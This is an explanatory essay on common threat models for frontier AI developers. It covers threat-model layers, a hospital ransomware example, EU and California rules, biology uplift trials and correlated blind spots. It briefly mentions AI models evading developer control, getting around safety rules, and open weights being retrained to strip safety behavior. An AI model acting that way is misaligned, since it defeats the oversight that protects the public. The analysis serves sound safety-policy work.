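# Common Threat Models for AI Developers: Comparable Results and Correlated Blind Spots

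## Threat models and the parts of them that can be standardized

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, test new models for abilities that could help someone do great damage. To choose the tests, they need some idea of how the damage would come about. A threat model is an explicit account of an actor or failure, the steps by which an AI system could contribute to harm, and the harm that results. The actor might be a criminal gang or a government, and the failure might be a model that escapes its operators' control. A harm pathway is a single causal route from the actor or failure to the harm, and a threat model can contain many.

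AI developers borrowed threat modeling from cybersecurity and national security. They use it mainly in their frontier safety policies, the published rules for how they test their most capable models and what they do when a model crosses a set threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such policies in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies followed. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time of the report were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report says developers do some threat modeling in-house, commission some from outside experts, and draw on independent research for the rest.

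A common threat model is one that several developers use, by agreement or because a rule requires it. A threat model has several parts, and developers could share some of them but not others. Much of the argument over common threat models depends on which parts people have in mind.

### From an attacker to a test

Suppose three people with some training in computing want to extort money from a regional hospital group. They trick an employee into opening an attachment, which gives them control of one office computer. From there they have to reach the server that holds the patient records. Then they lock the records and demand payment. If the hospitals cannot restore the records from backups, they cancel operations and turn ambulances away, and patients come to harm.

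*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists what a well-formed scenario should contain: the initiating hazard or threat, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order, the points at which barriers may hold or fail, and the final harm. To meet that standard, the hospital story needs its preconditions and barriers spelled out. The preconditions include a network on which an office computer can reach the records server. The barriers include the email filter, the staff who watch the network, and the backups. If the three attackers use an AI model, the barriers also include the model's refusal to help and the developer's monitoring of suspicious accounts.

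To turn this story into a test, an analyst first asks where such a group usually fails. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends looking for these bottlenecks, because help from an AI matters most there. Suppose the three can already write a convincing email but don't know how to move through the network once they are inside. The test should measure whether a model can supply that skill. Engineers could build a simulated hospital network (a "cyber range"), give the model access to one office computer, and count how often it reaches the mock records server. Or they could run a controlled trial in which some novices attempt the task with the model and others with only a search engine. A test of how well the model writes deceptive emails would be cheaper but nearly useless for this pathway, because the group can already write them.

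The test depends on the actor. A state intelligence service does not need help crossing a hospital's network, so a high score on the range is little evidence of what the model would add to the service's abilities. The analyst might instead test whether the model finds undiscovered software flaws.

A score on the range measures capability, not risk. Touzet and colleagues divide risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns those steps a likelihood and a severity. They call capability scores "input parameters to a risk model, not the output", and complain that public attempts at risk estimation mostly stop at the scores.

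Some illustrative figures show how much lies between the two. Let the attackers get their first computer in half of their attempts. Without AI they go on to reach the records server 5 percent of the time, and with AI 30 percent. Once they have locked the records, the hospitals fail to restore them 40 percent of the time. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then:

- without AI: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.01
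- with AI: 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.06

If groups like this one make 200 attempts a year and each success costs $20 million, the model adds 10 successful attacks and $200 million of damage a year. A second developer, whose model has the same score, might assume 1,000 attempts and report 50 added attacks and $1 billion of damage. A reader who saw only the totals would think the second model is five times as dangerous. Two developers' results are comparable if a difference between them reflects the developers' systems and not their assumptions. These results are not comparable, because they differ only in the assumed number of attempts.

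The calculation is also cruder than it looks. Each percentage has to be the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps succeeded, and the range supplies at most one of these percentages, usually from a network that nobody is defending. The 200 attempts are not independent either. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so an analyst who assumes independence will underestimate the chance that an attempt eventually succeeds.

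### Six layers that developers could share

Sources disagree about what "threat modeling" covers and whether to use the term. Touzet and colleagues treat it as the branch of risk modeling that deals with an adversary who intends harm, but note that some sources, including the US standards agency NIST, also count threats without an adversary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code that AI companies can follow to comply with the European Union's AI Act, uses "risk modelling" instead because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The broader sense of "threat modeling" is more useful here because developers also write threat models for AI systems that cause harm without any attacker.

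Vocabulary is one of six layers of a threat model that developers could standardize. In the table, "uplift" means the help an AI gives an attacker beyond what the attacker could get elsewhere.

| Layer | What developers would share | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The meanings of terms | What counts as "significant uplift" |
| Document format | The headings and order of a report | A set place for the attackers, the steps, the test and its result |
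| Description of actors | Skill, numbers, money, time and access | Three people with some training and no inside access |
| List of harm pathways | The routes that every developer examines | Entry by email, then the records server, then extortion |
| Numerical assumptions | Rates, probabilities and costs | 200 attempts a year at $20 million per success |
| Thresholds for action | The result at which a developer adds safeguards or holds a model back | Extra safeguards once the model reaches the server in half its runs |

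A proposal to "standardize" may concern any of these. The California Legislature called for "standardized" reporting in the opening findings of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), its 2025 law on advanced AI. This is mostly a matter of format. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which developers build their own risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with risk limits fixed in advance. Developers would then share the same thresholds, but each would still do much of its own modeling. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* aims for "shared understandings" of the threat models themselves. Someone could reasonably favor one of these and oppose the other two.

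Vocabulary and format are the easiest layers to share. Sharing them spares an overseer from translating one company's report into another's terms, and it doesn't require developers to agree on any claims about the world. But it can make reports look more comparable than they are. The two developers in the calculation above could fill in the same form and enter $200 million and $1 billion in the same box.

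A common description of actors has a greater effect, because it determines what the test measures. If every developer tests with the same three novices in mind, their scores relate to the same question, but none of the tests would measure what a model adds to a team of professionals.

Standardizing the list of harm pathways seems to offer the greatest benefit and carry the greatest risk. A shared list ensures that no developer omits a pathway experts already know about. It can also spread a blind spot, which is a real harm pathway that an analysis leaves out. Developers have a correlated blind spot when they miss a pathway together more often than they would if their omissions were independent. The balance of benefit and risk depends a good deal on whether the list is a minimum to which each developer must add, or whether companies come to treat it as complete.

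Shared numbers would improve comparability the most. With an agreed figure for attempts per year, the two hospital estimates would match, as they should for two models with the same score. But if that figure were wrong, every estimate would be off in the same direction, and no company's result would differ from the others in a way that revealed the error.

Thresholds for action are different because they express how much risk a company or a society will accept. Two developers could agree on every fact about the hospital attack and still set different thresholds. They could also agree on the threshold but measure risk from different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report, some developers use a fixed historical baseline, while others count only the risk their model adds to what already exists. A company that uses the second method can accept more danger each year as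 its competitors release stronger models, which the Forum calls "risk creep". A common threshold that was too lenient would let every company release models that are too dangerous, but it would not make a pathway to harm harder to find.

The layers also depend on one another. For example, a common limit on expected damage constrains developers very little if each developer chooses its own figure for the number of attacks per year.

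### How far standardization had gone by December 2026

Developers' own efforts to standardize threat models take place mostly through the Frontier Model Forum. Its 2025 report found a consensus emerging on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behavior by AI systems. Every member's policy covered at least two of them. The Forum's 2026 cyber report advises companies to describe an attack as a sequence of steps using established schemes such as the Cyber Kill Chain, state their assumptions about attackers' skills and resources, and consider linking each threat model to particular capability tests. It also identifies two thresholds that recur across members' policies: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out an attack from start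 to finish on its own.

The Frontier Model Forum's report provides a partly shared vocabulary, a list of domains and a recommended procedure, but no agreed numbers. The Forum acknowledges that "significant" uplift has no agreed meaning, which may make it hard to compare companies reliably. Its members also haven't settled how much evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Microsoft's published cyber scale has four levels and OpenAI's has two, and the members' thresholds describe different attackers. Test methods also vary because each developer chooses which hacking tools to give the model during an exercise. The report is guidance, so members may depart from it.

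The European code has stronger legal backing. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, but signatories can show compliance with the AI Act by adhering to it. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not a signatory. On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's obligations on general-purpose AI. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

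The chapter standardizes domains of harm more than the threat models within them. Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Each must also search for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories write their own pathways to harm within the four domains, in "appropriate" number and detail. The hospital attack would plausibly fall under cyber offence, yet a signatory could meet its obligations with scenarios about power grids and never consider hospitals.

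The chapter defines one type of actor precisely. "Non-state external threats" are roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with major attack infrastructure of their own but no prior access to the target. This definition belongs to the security rules, which require developers to protect their models from theft by these and other actors. The chapter has no comparable profile of the people who might misuse a model.

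Developers choose almost all of the numerical assumptions themselves. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but a label such as "moderate" is an acceptable estimate. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached, but it decides where to set the thresholds. Some companies' policies also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow them to proceed because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office insisted at a July 2026 meeting of signatories that companies use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

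The chapter standardizes vocabulary more fully than any other layer, with a long glossary. However, one entry discourages uniformity. Signatories must use risk modeling methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond "best practice", meaning whatever providers already accept as best. Read literally, a company that only copies the industry's usual method doesn't meet this requirement.

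The chapter also requires a signatory to send the AI Office a report before it releases a model. The report must include the results of the risk modeling, the assumptions about how people will use the model, an account of how the developer ran and scored each relevant test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The chapter does not supply a form for the report. METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates AI models, has drafted a template framework that marks which parts derive from the code. An earlier METR template includes sample scenarios and a sample cyber tier, with a note that developers may customize the wording because the code does not prescribe it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare because their methods,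 baselines and reporting formats differ.

California's approach relies on disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The most precise term in the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

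Under such a definition, whether the hospital attack counts can depend on how closely the attackers oversee the model. If three people direct it step by step, they are exercising oversight, so on the plain wording their attack falls outside the term, regardless of how many patients die. If they hand the whole operation to an AI agent and leave it unsupervised, the same attack falls within the term, provided the harm is large enough. A $20 million incident is too small, and ten of them in a year would not qualify either, because the statute applies to single incidents. Harmful manipulation is one of Europe's four specified risks but has no entry of its own in California's list. The amount of harm that counts also varies. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report puts the economic damage covered by its members' policies at tens of billions of dollars, well above California's figure.

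Beyond that definition, SB 53 leaves the threat model to the company. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its own thresholds, and with each new frontier model it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It does not have to write scenarios, adopt a standard attacker or estimate a probability. The Legislature called for standardized reporting, but there is no standard form, and a company may put the summaries in a larger document of its own design. The framework must also describe how the company approaches incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which could bring developers' approaches closer together over time. If the Forum's members ever agreed on a full threat model, every large developer in California would have to explain publicly what it did about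 that model.

Supporters of common threat models argue that until developers share more of these layers, overseers cannot tell whether a better result comes from a safer system or a more lenient assumption. They also argue that scarce experts are duplicating each other's work in the meantime. Opponents argue that developers who share these layers will all overlook the same harm, and will fill in the common model instead of thinking through threats themselves, as they used to.

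## The benefits of common threat models

Supporters expect common threat models to make results comparable, save expert work and make oversight easier. These benefits rest on different premises, and developers can get one without the others. In 2025, for example, researchers tested models from three companies in a single laboratory trial. The trial saved a great deal of work but could not show which company's model gave the most help.

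### Comparable results

Common threat models make results more comparable only if developers' results now differ partly because of their assumptions and the common model sets the assumptions that matter. There is fairly good evidence that developers assume different attackers or don't say which attacker they assume. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the twelve developers that had published frontier safety policies by April 21, 2026. Zhang copied out every description of a person or group who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

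Magic, a startup, gives one of the most detailed descriptions of an attacker. Its cyberattacker has the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. Amazon's cyberattacker has an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations but no stated budget or deadline. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" and OpenAI to "professional hackers". For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic describes people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and, separately, moderately resourced teams with expert support. Meta mentions small cells of "low or moderate skill actors". Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe no attacker in either domain.

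The survey covers only policies, and a company with a vague policy may still report its tests precisely. But the policies contain the thresholds for adding safeguards. If a company promises extra safeguards once its model significantly helps a "low-skilled" attacker, outsiders can't check the promise until someone defines "low-skilled".

A vague threat model also affects how developers score tests. Zhang asks whether a tester should give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred, which depends on how much time and money the attacker has. If a model has a 3 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 14 percent over five attempts and 95 percent over a hundred. Two developers with identical models could therefore report different figures.

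The choice of test participants can reverse a ranking, for example when developer A tests its model with novices and developer B tests its model with experts on the same task.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A (novices) | 2% | 6% | 3.0 | 4 points |
| Developer B (experts) | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 10 points |

A's model looks more dangerous if we compare ratios, and B's looks more dangerous if we compare differences. To find out which adds more successful attacks, an analyst has to multiply each difference by the number of attempts. A's model adds more if novices make over two and a half times as many attempts as experts, but neither developer's test measures how many attempts each group makes.

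The two developers could agree to report only differences, but the comparison would still fail because they tested their models on different groups of people. Suppose each developer then tests the other's group. A's model raises the experts' success from 40 to 55 percent, and B's raises the novices' from 2 to 3 percent. A's model therefore helps both groups more, whether measured by ratio or difference, so the original comparison of differences ranked the models in the wrong order. A common description of attackers is useful mainly because it lets developers test the same kind of people on the same task. They then start from the same baseline, so ratios and differences must rank the models in the same order.

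A common threat model does not always provide a single ranking. If developer A's model helped novices more and developer B's helped experts more, an overseer would still have to decide how many of each group to expect and how much harm each could do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives a realistic example. State programs may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already capable, but a modest improvement could matter more when specialists with advanced equipment use it. The paper recommends that developers report results separately for each group of users.

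Published studies of biological risk show how hard it is to compare results from different designs. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies with human participants since 2023. In one, 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI on computer-based tasks. Another, with 15 teams, found no significant effect on the average score. A third reported ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for its Claude Sonnet 4. A reader can reasonably compare the third study's two ratios, but comparing 4.16 with 2.53 would be close to meaningless because the people, tasks and models all differ.

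Research on company ratings gives some idea of how much a shared list of harm pathways would help. Several agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, and investors use the ratings to choose stocks. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' ratings moved together perfectly. Credit ratings correlate at 0.99.

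To explain the disagreement, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined the categories into a rating. They attributed 38 percent of the disagreement to differences in scope, such as when one agency counted lobbying and another ignored it. They attributed 56 percent to differences in how agencies measured the same thing. One agency might judge labor practices by staff turnover, for example, and another by the number of lawsuits. They attributed the remaining 6 percent to differences in the weight agencies gave each category.

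Scope corresponds roughly to the list of harm pathways, and measurement to the tests. Zhang cites the study in support of a common framework but mentions only the 38 percent attributed to scope. Measurement accounted for a larger share. If AI testing is similar, developers who agreed on a list of pathways but designed their own tests would still disagree a good deal. The exact percentages describe company ratings and may not hold for AI.

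Berg and colleagues add that agencies can agree more on scope only by concentrating on the categories they share. AI developers could avoid this narrowing by adopting the longest list of categories, though each would then have more tests to run.

They also found that an agency that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in the others. This "rater effect" explains 15 percent of the variation in category scores. The researchers could detect it because all six agencies rated the same companies. AI developers mostly rate their own models, so someone comparing two developers' reports can't tell whether a better result comes from a safer system or a more lenient assessor. A common threat model leaves less room for leniency. Having a single outside team test every developer's models would address the problem more directly.

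### Comparable results can be wrong

A common threat model can produce results that are comparable but far from the true risk, because it ranks systems only on the pathways it includes.

Take again the criminals who extort money from hospitals. Suppose the common threat model includes entry by deceptive email and leaves out entry through a company that supplies the hospitals' software. The true figures for two AI models are:

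| | Added attacks per year by email | Added attacks per year through the supplier | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Model B | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Both developers follow the common threat model and measure the email pathway perfectly. They report 10 and 15 attacks. These results are fully comparable, since the difference comes entirely from the systems, but they rank the systems in the wrong order.

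Model A appears safer than model B if it adds less harm through the pathways that the common threat model covers. That ranking is wrong only if A also adds more harm than B through the omitted pathways, and this difference is larger than the difference in covered harm. Here, A adds 5 fewer attacks than B through the covered pathways but 25 more through the omitted supplier route, so the ranking is wrong. If the supplier route had added 30 attacks for both models, the ranking would have been correct.

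Someone who only wants to choose the safer of two models can therefore tolerate an omission that affects both about equally, but a regulator with a fixed limit cannot. Suppose the limit is 20 added attacks per year and the omitted supplier route adds 30 for each model. If the developers report 10 and 15, both models pass even though their true totals, 40 and 45, exceed the limit.

Uniform methods also remove one way to discover that a measurement is poor. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that corrects for the noise in one agency's ESG ratings by using other agencies' ratings, and estimates that noise makes up more than 60 percent of the scores. The method works only because the agencies' errors are partly independent. If every agency had used the same procedure, the ratings would have agreed, and a reader might have mistaken the agreement for accuracy.

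Partly for this reason, Berg and colleagues oppose a standard ESG rating, which they say would "set in stone an imperfect measure" and discourage research into better ones. But they want regulators to standardize the data companies disclose, and they want a common set of categories so that readers can compare agencies' scores on each topic. The agencies would then still disagree about how to interpret the facts, but not about the facts themselves. AI developers could similarly share a vocabulary, a format and perhaps a description of attackers, while still making their own estimates of risk.

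### Saved expert work

Sharing saves work if qualified people are scarce, the work is similar across developers, and coordinating takes less effort than repeating the work. The best-documented case is a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, known as a human uplift study.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique, and they had to work out for themselves which supplies they needed.

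There were 39 four-hour sessions, and the average participant attended 37 of them, so participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory in total. The organizers also needed an independent statistician to assign the groups, coordinators to carry samples to assessors who did not know which group had produced them, a three-person committee to rule on attendance, and an advisory board with expertise in biosecurity, virology and national security. Staff from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI helped with design and operations, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the work.

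No company could run a trial like this for each of its models. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the organizers says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work. He thinks the shortage of people, especially people who can run such an operation, is a greater obstacle than money. Companies also usually have only a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, and four new frontier models came out during the trial.

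The results strengthen the case for pooling, mainly because they were uncertain. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The organizers had expected success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their later analysis of all five tasks suggests that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range is from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about how much current ones would add.

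A trial that could settle the matter would have to be much larger. The organizers planned for about 75 people in each group, but by the same method, detecting a rise in success from 6 to 12 percent would take nearly 400 in each. Several companies might manage a trial of that size together, but it is hard to imagine each of them running one alone.

However, this trial can't rank the companies, because it pooled their models. Participants with AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI and switch among them as they liked, so the trial estimates what a novice gains from access to all three companies' models. According to METR's account, most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model for the participants is easy. That is true if the participants share the models, but to rank the models, the organizers would have to recruit a separate group for each one.

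Even then, a joint trial would save work. If three developers each ran a trial with 75 people using AI and 75 without, they would need 450 participants. A joint trial with one group for each developer's AI and one shared group without AI would need only 300 participants and one set of organizers.

Developers can share some parts of this work more easily than others:

| Part of the work | Can another developer reuse it? |
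|---|---|
| Description of the attackers and the steps they must complete | Mostly, because it concerns the attackers and not the AI |
| Success rate of people without AI | Yes, for the same task and similar people |
| Design of the tasks and rules for scoring them | Mostly |
| Measurement of how much a particular model helps | No |
| Tests of refusals, filters and account monitoring | No, because each company builds its own |
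| Decision about how to release the model | No |

The success rate without AI may be the most valuable item to share. According to METR, experts had disagreed widely about how well novices would do unaided. Now that they have a figure, they can more easily interpret a later trial that finds a gain of, say, 15 percentage points.

A common threat model could give false reassurance in the lower rows of the table. The models in the trial ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how much help the models could give, and a company still has to find out how much of that help gets past its own filters. The risk from the same attacker with the same plan may also differ greatly between companies, depending on how they release their models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the filters later or cut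 off a suspicious user. Zhang notes that a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can do neither, and that users can retrain the model to remove its safety behavior.

Much of the saving doesn't depend on a common threat model, because developers can share findings while each decides what to do with them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, member companies already exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities under a voluntary agreement, and the Forum has used these exchanges to develop guidance and test datasets. A company can use a test dataset from the Forum and still add pathways that no other member has considered. Saved work is therefore a good argument for sharing research, but a weaker one for requiring every developer to adopt the same list of pathways.

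Shared evidence can also bring opinions closer together, with or without good reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of people's estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts. Some of them presumably learned from the trial, but others may just have moved toward the group. Because they received both kinds of information, the narrowing alone doesn't show which happened.

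The trial directly addressed only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. METR argues that trials of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons will be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Sharing the novice trial has a large benefit if experts use the time they save to start on these harder trials, but it only saves money if companies treat the novice trial as sufficient.

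### Oversight

More uniform reports could help regulators and auditors in several ways, some of which require only a common format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes such a format for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with 28 criteria and a three-page template. For each test, a report must state the type of attacker, the form of misuse and the AI capability that causes concern. For full credit, it must also state which scores would indicate that the capability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test.

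In the sample entry, the attackers are a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, who are trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The fictional developer has registered in advance that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. An auditor reading this entry can ask whether $15,000 is too low a budget or 60 percent too high a threshold. Without the entry, the auditor would first have to find out what the developer had assumed.

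McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 outside experts and tried to keep the burden on developers small. They hope the template will even save developers time, since companies write these reports under pressure to release. But they say that the standard covers only the quality of reporting, and that a report can comply even if its tests are "highly flawed". Two developers could therefore both comply fully after running completely different experiments.

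A common format can also serve several regulators at once. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, sets out a format for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally, often for weeks or months before release. A single report is meant to satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice. Developers would have less to write, and officials in all three places could discuss the same evidence.

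If developers show their intermediate figures in a standard form, an overseer can sometimes make the results comparable afterwards, even if no one agreed on the numbers in advance. In the earlier hospital example, the totals of $200 million and $1 billion differed only because one developer assumed 200 attempts per year and the other 1,000. A regulator who can see both assumptions can put 200 into the second calculation and also get $200 million.

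A regulator can replace some figures in a developer's threat model and recalculate the result, but can't do the same for the choice of test participants. If a developer tested only experts, finding out what novices would have done would take another experiment. Developers therefore have more reason to agree beforehand on which attackers to test for than on figures a regulator can easily replace.

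Touzet and colleagues sketch a more ambitious use for reports, in a system that combines developers' models, outside audits and preset limits. Developers would have to estimate the probability of harm and its size in real-world terms, such as economic damage or lives affected. Regulators would use these estimates to decide whether a developer may deploy its AI system. International bodies set standards for such work in nuclear power, aviation and banking. The proposal leaves open who would set the standards for AI, who would do the audits, and whether the public would see the results.

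The proposal requires more than a common format. Suppose the limit for the hospital attack is $300 million of damage per year. The developer that assumed 200 attempts passes with $200 million, while the developer that assumed 1,000 fails with $1 billion, although its AI model is no more capable. The regulator has punished the second developer for a more pessimistic assumption, which gives other companies a reason to make optimistic ones. Bank supervisors had a similar problem when banks' own models assigned different risk weights to similar assets. An auditor could reject a figure that is plainly too low, but for many of these quantities the evidence allows a wide range. The regulator would probably have to fix the most important numbers or at least set limits on them.

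Engineers who design nuclear plants prepare for a fixed list of accidents and prove that the plant can withstand each one. Touzet and colleagues argue that such a list is unworkable for advanced AI because companies deploy the same model in countless settings, new abilities can emerge unexpectedly, and a model may find ways around its safety rules. Their proposal therefore supports common limits and common standards of method, but gives some reason to distrust a fixed list of scenarios.

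Some researchers doubt that the underlying studies should aim for a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes the development of a small laboratory study, advises against designing such studies around a statistical test of whether AI helps. It argues that regulators and developers do not currently face a yes-or-no decision that depends on one result, and that researchers would learn more from a detailed account of how AI changes what people do. Such an account is useful to an analyst looking for new pathways, but it is hard to compare with a limit. A regulator who licensed models would face the yes-or-no decision that the paper says does not yet exist.

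Zhang argues that a common way to describe attackers reveals disagreements that are now hidden. Two laboratories may appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers, so that each measures "a delta against a different zero". Critics of standardization object that organizations have good reasons for using different threat models and that a shared framework would constrain them. Zhang replies that organizations can describe attackers in the same way without agreeing about which ones matter.

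Zhang's framework describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organization, equipment, money and time. One example is a radicalized researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone in a shared university laboratory with less than $1,000 and several months to spare. Another is a group of five criminals who have more money and more skill with AI, know little about their targets, and want to be paid within a week. These attackers require different tests, though a policy might describe both as "moderately capable". Because the researcher already knows the biology, Zhang suggests testing whether AI helps trained biologists plan. For the criminals, a developer should test whether AI speeds up research on targets.

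Under Zhang's plan, developers would publish these profiles in their safety policies, and an outside body would check that their tests matched them. The same body could keep a public registry of profiles and results. If developers had to register a profile before testing, they could not choose one afterwards to suit the result. The registry would also show which kinds of attacker nobody had tested for. The six attributes allow 12,500 combinations, so most would never be tested, but a large gap, such as well-funded groups with years to prepare, would be easy to see.

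The reply to critics is convincing about vocabulary, format, and the language developers use to describe attackers, but not about the choice of attackers. If one developer registers the researcher and another registers the criminals, readers now know why the results differ, which is an improvement, but they still can't tell which model is more dangerous. To tell, they would need the developers to agree on at least one common profile. Zhang is right that a shared language leaves developers free to disagree, but the comparisons Zhang also hopes for require them to give up some of that freedom.

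The framework also leaves out the other layers of a threat model. Two developers could register the same profile of a criminal group but consider different routes into the hospital, assume different numbers of such groups, or accept different amounts of damage. Because every profile describes a person or an organization, the registry would have no entry for an AI system that causes harm without an attacker.

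## How likely developers are to miss the same harm

Opponents of common threat models worry that developers who share one will all miss the same harm. Their argument depends on the assumption that developers who work separately leave out different things, so that one company catches what another misses. For example, if five developers each had a one-in-five chance of missing a pathway, and their misses were independent, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 times.

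Engineers have used the same reasoning for backup equipment and for programs that several teams write separately, and it has often proved far too optimistic. This engineering evidence is the best available, because nobody seems to have measured how often AI developers miss the same pathway. The reasons behind the engineering numbers mostly apply to threat models, although the numbers themselves don't.

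### Backups that fail together

A chemical plant might have a sensor that triggers a shutdown when the pressure gets too high. If the sensor fails to respond in one emergency out of 100, a second sensor ought to reduce that to one in 10,000. But solids can plug a pipe connection that the two sensors share, or a technician can miscalibrate both on the same afternoon. Engineers call this a common-mode failure: several supposedly separate safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. ("Common-cause failure" is a broader term for failures that share a cause, whether or not the safeguards fail in the same way.)

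In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The technician's misunderstanding of the instructions is a root cause. The coupling factor is that the same technician services both sensors, which exposes both to that misunderstanding. Other coupling factors include shared designs, software and written procedures. Two AI developers that consult the same virologist also have a coupling factor.

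Engineers can reduce failures of every kind by training the technician better. They can also assign a different technician to each sensor, which makes the sensors less likely to fail together but doesn't make either one more reliable.

The most common way to put a number on the problem is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The analyst assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, β, comes from a cause that disables all the components at once, and that the rest happen independently. If a component fails at rate λ, then:

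λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here (1 − β)λ is the rate of independent failures and βλ is the rate of common ones. If β is 5 percent, the chance that both pressure sensors fail in an emergency is roughly:

- from the common cause: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005
- from two separate failures: (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0001
- in total: 0.0006

That is six times the 0.0001 chance we would expect if the sensors failed independently. A third sensor would reduce the chance that all of them fail separately to about one in a million, but it would not change the 0.0005 chance of a shared failure. However many sensors the plant adds, the chance that all of them fail cannot drop below β times the failure rate of a single sensor.

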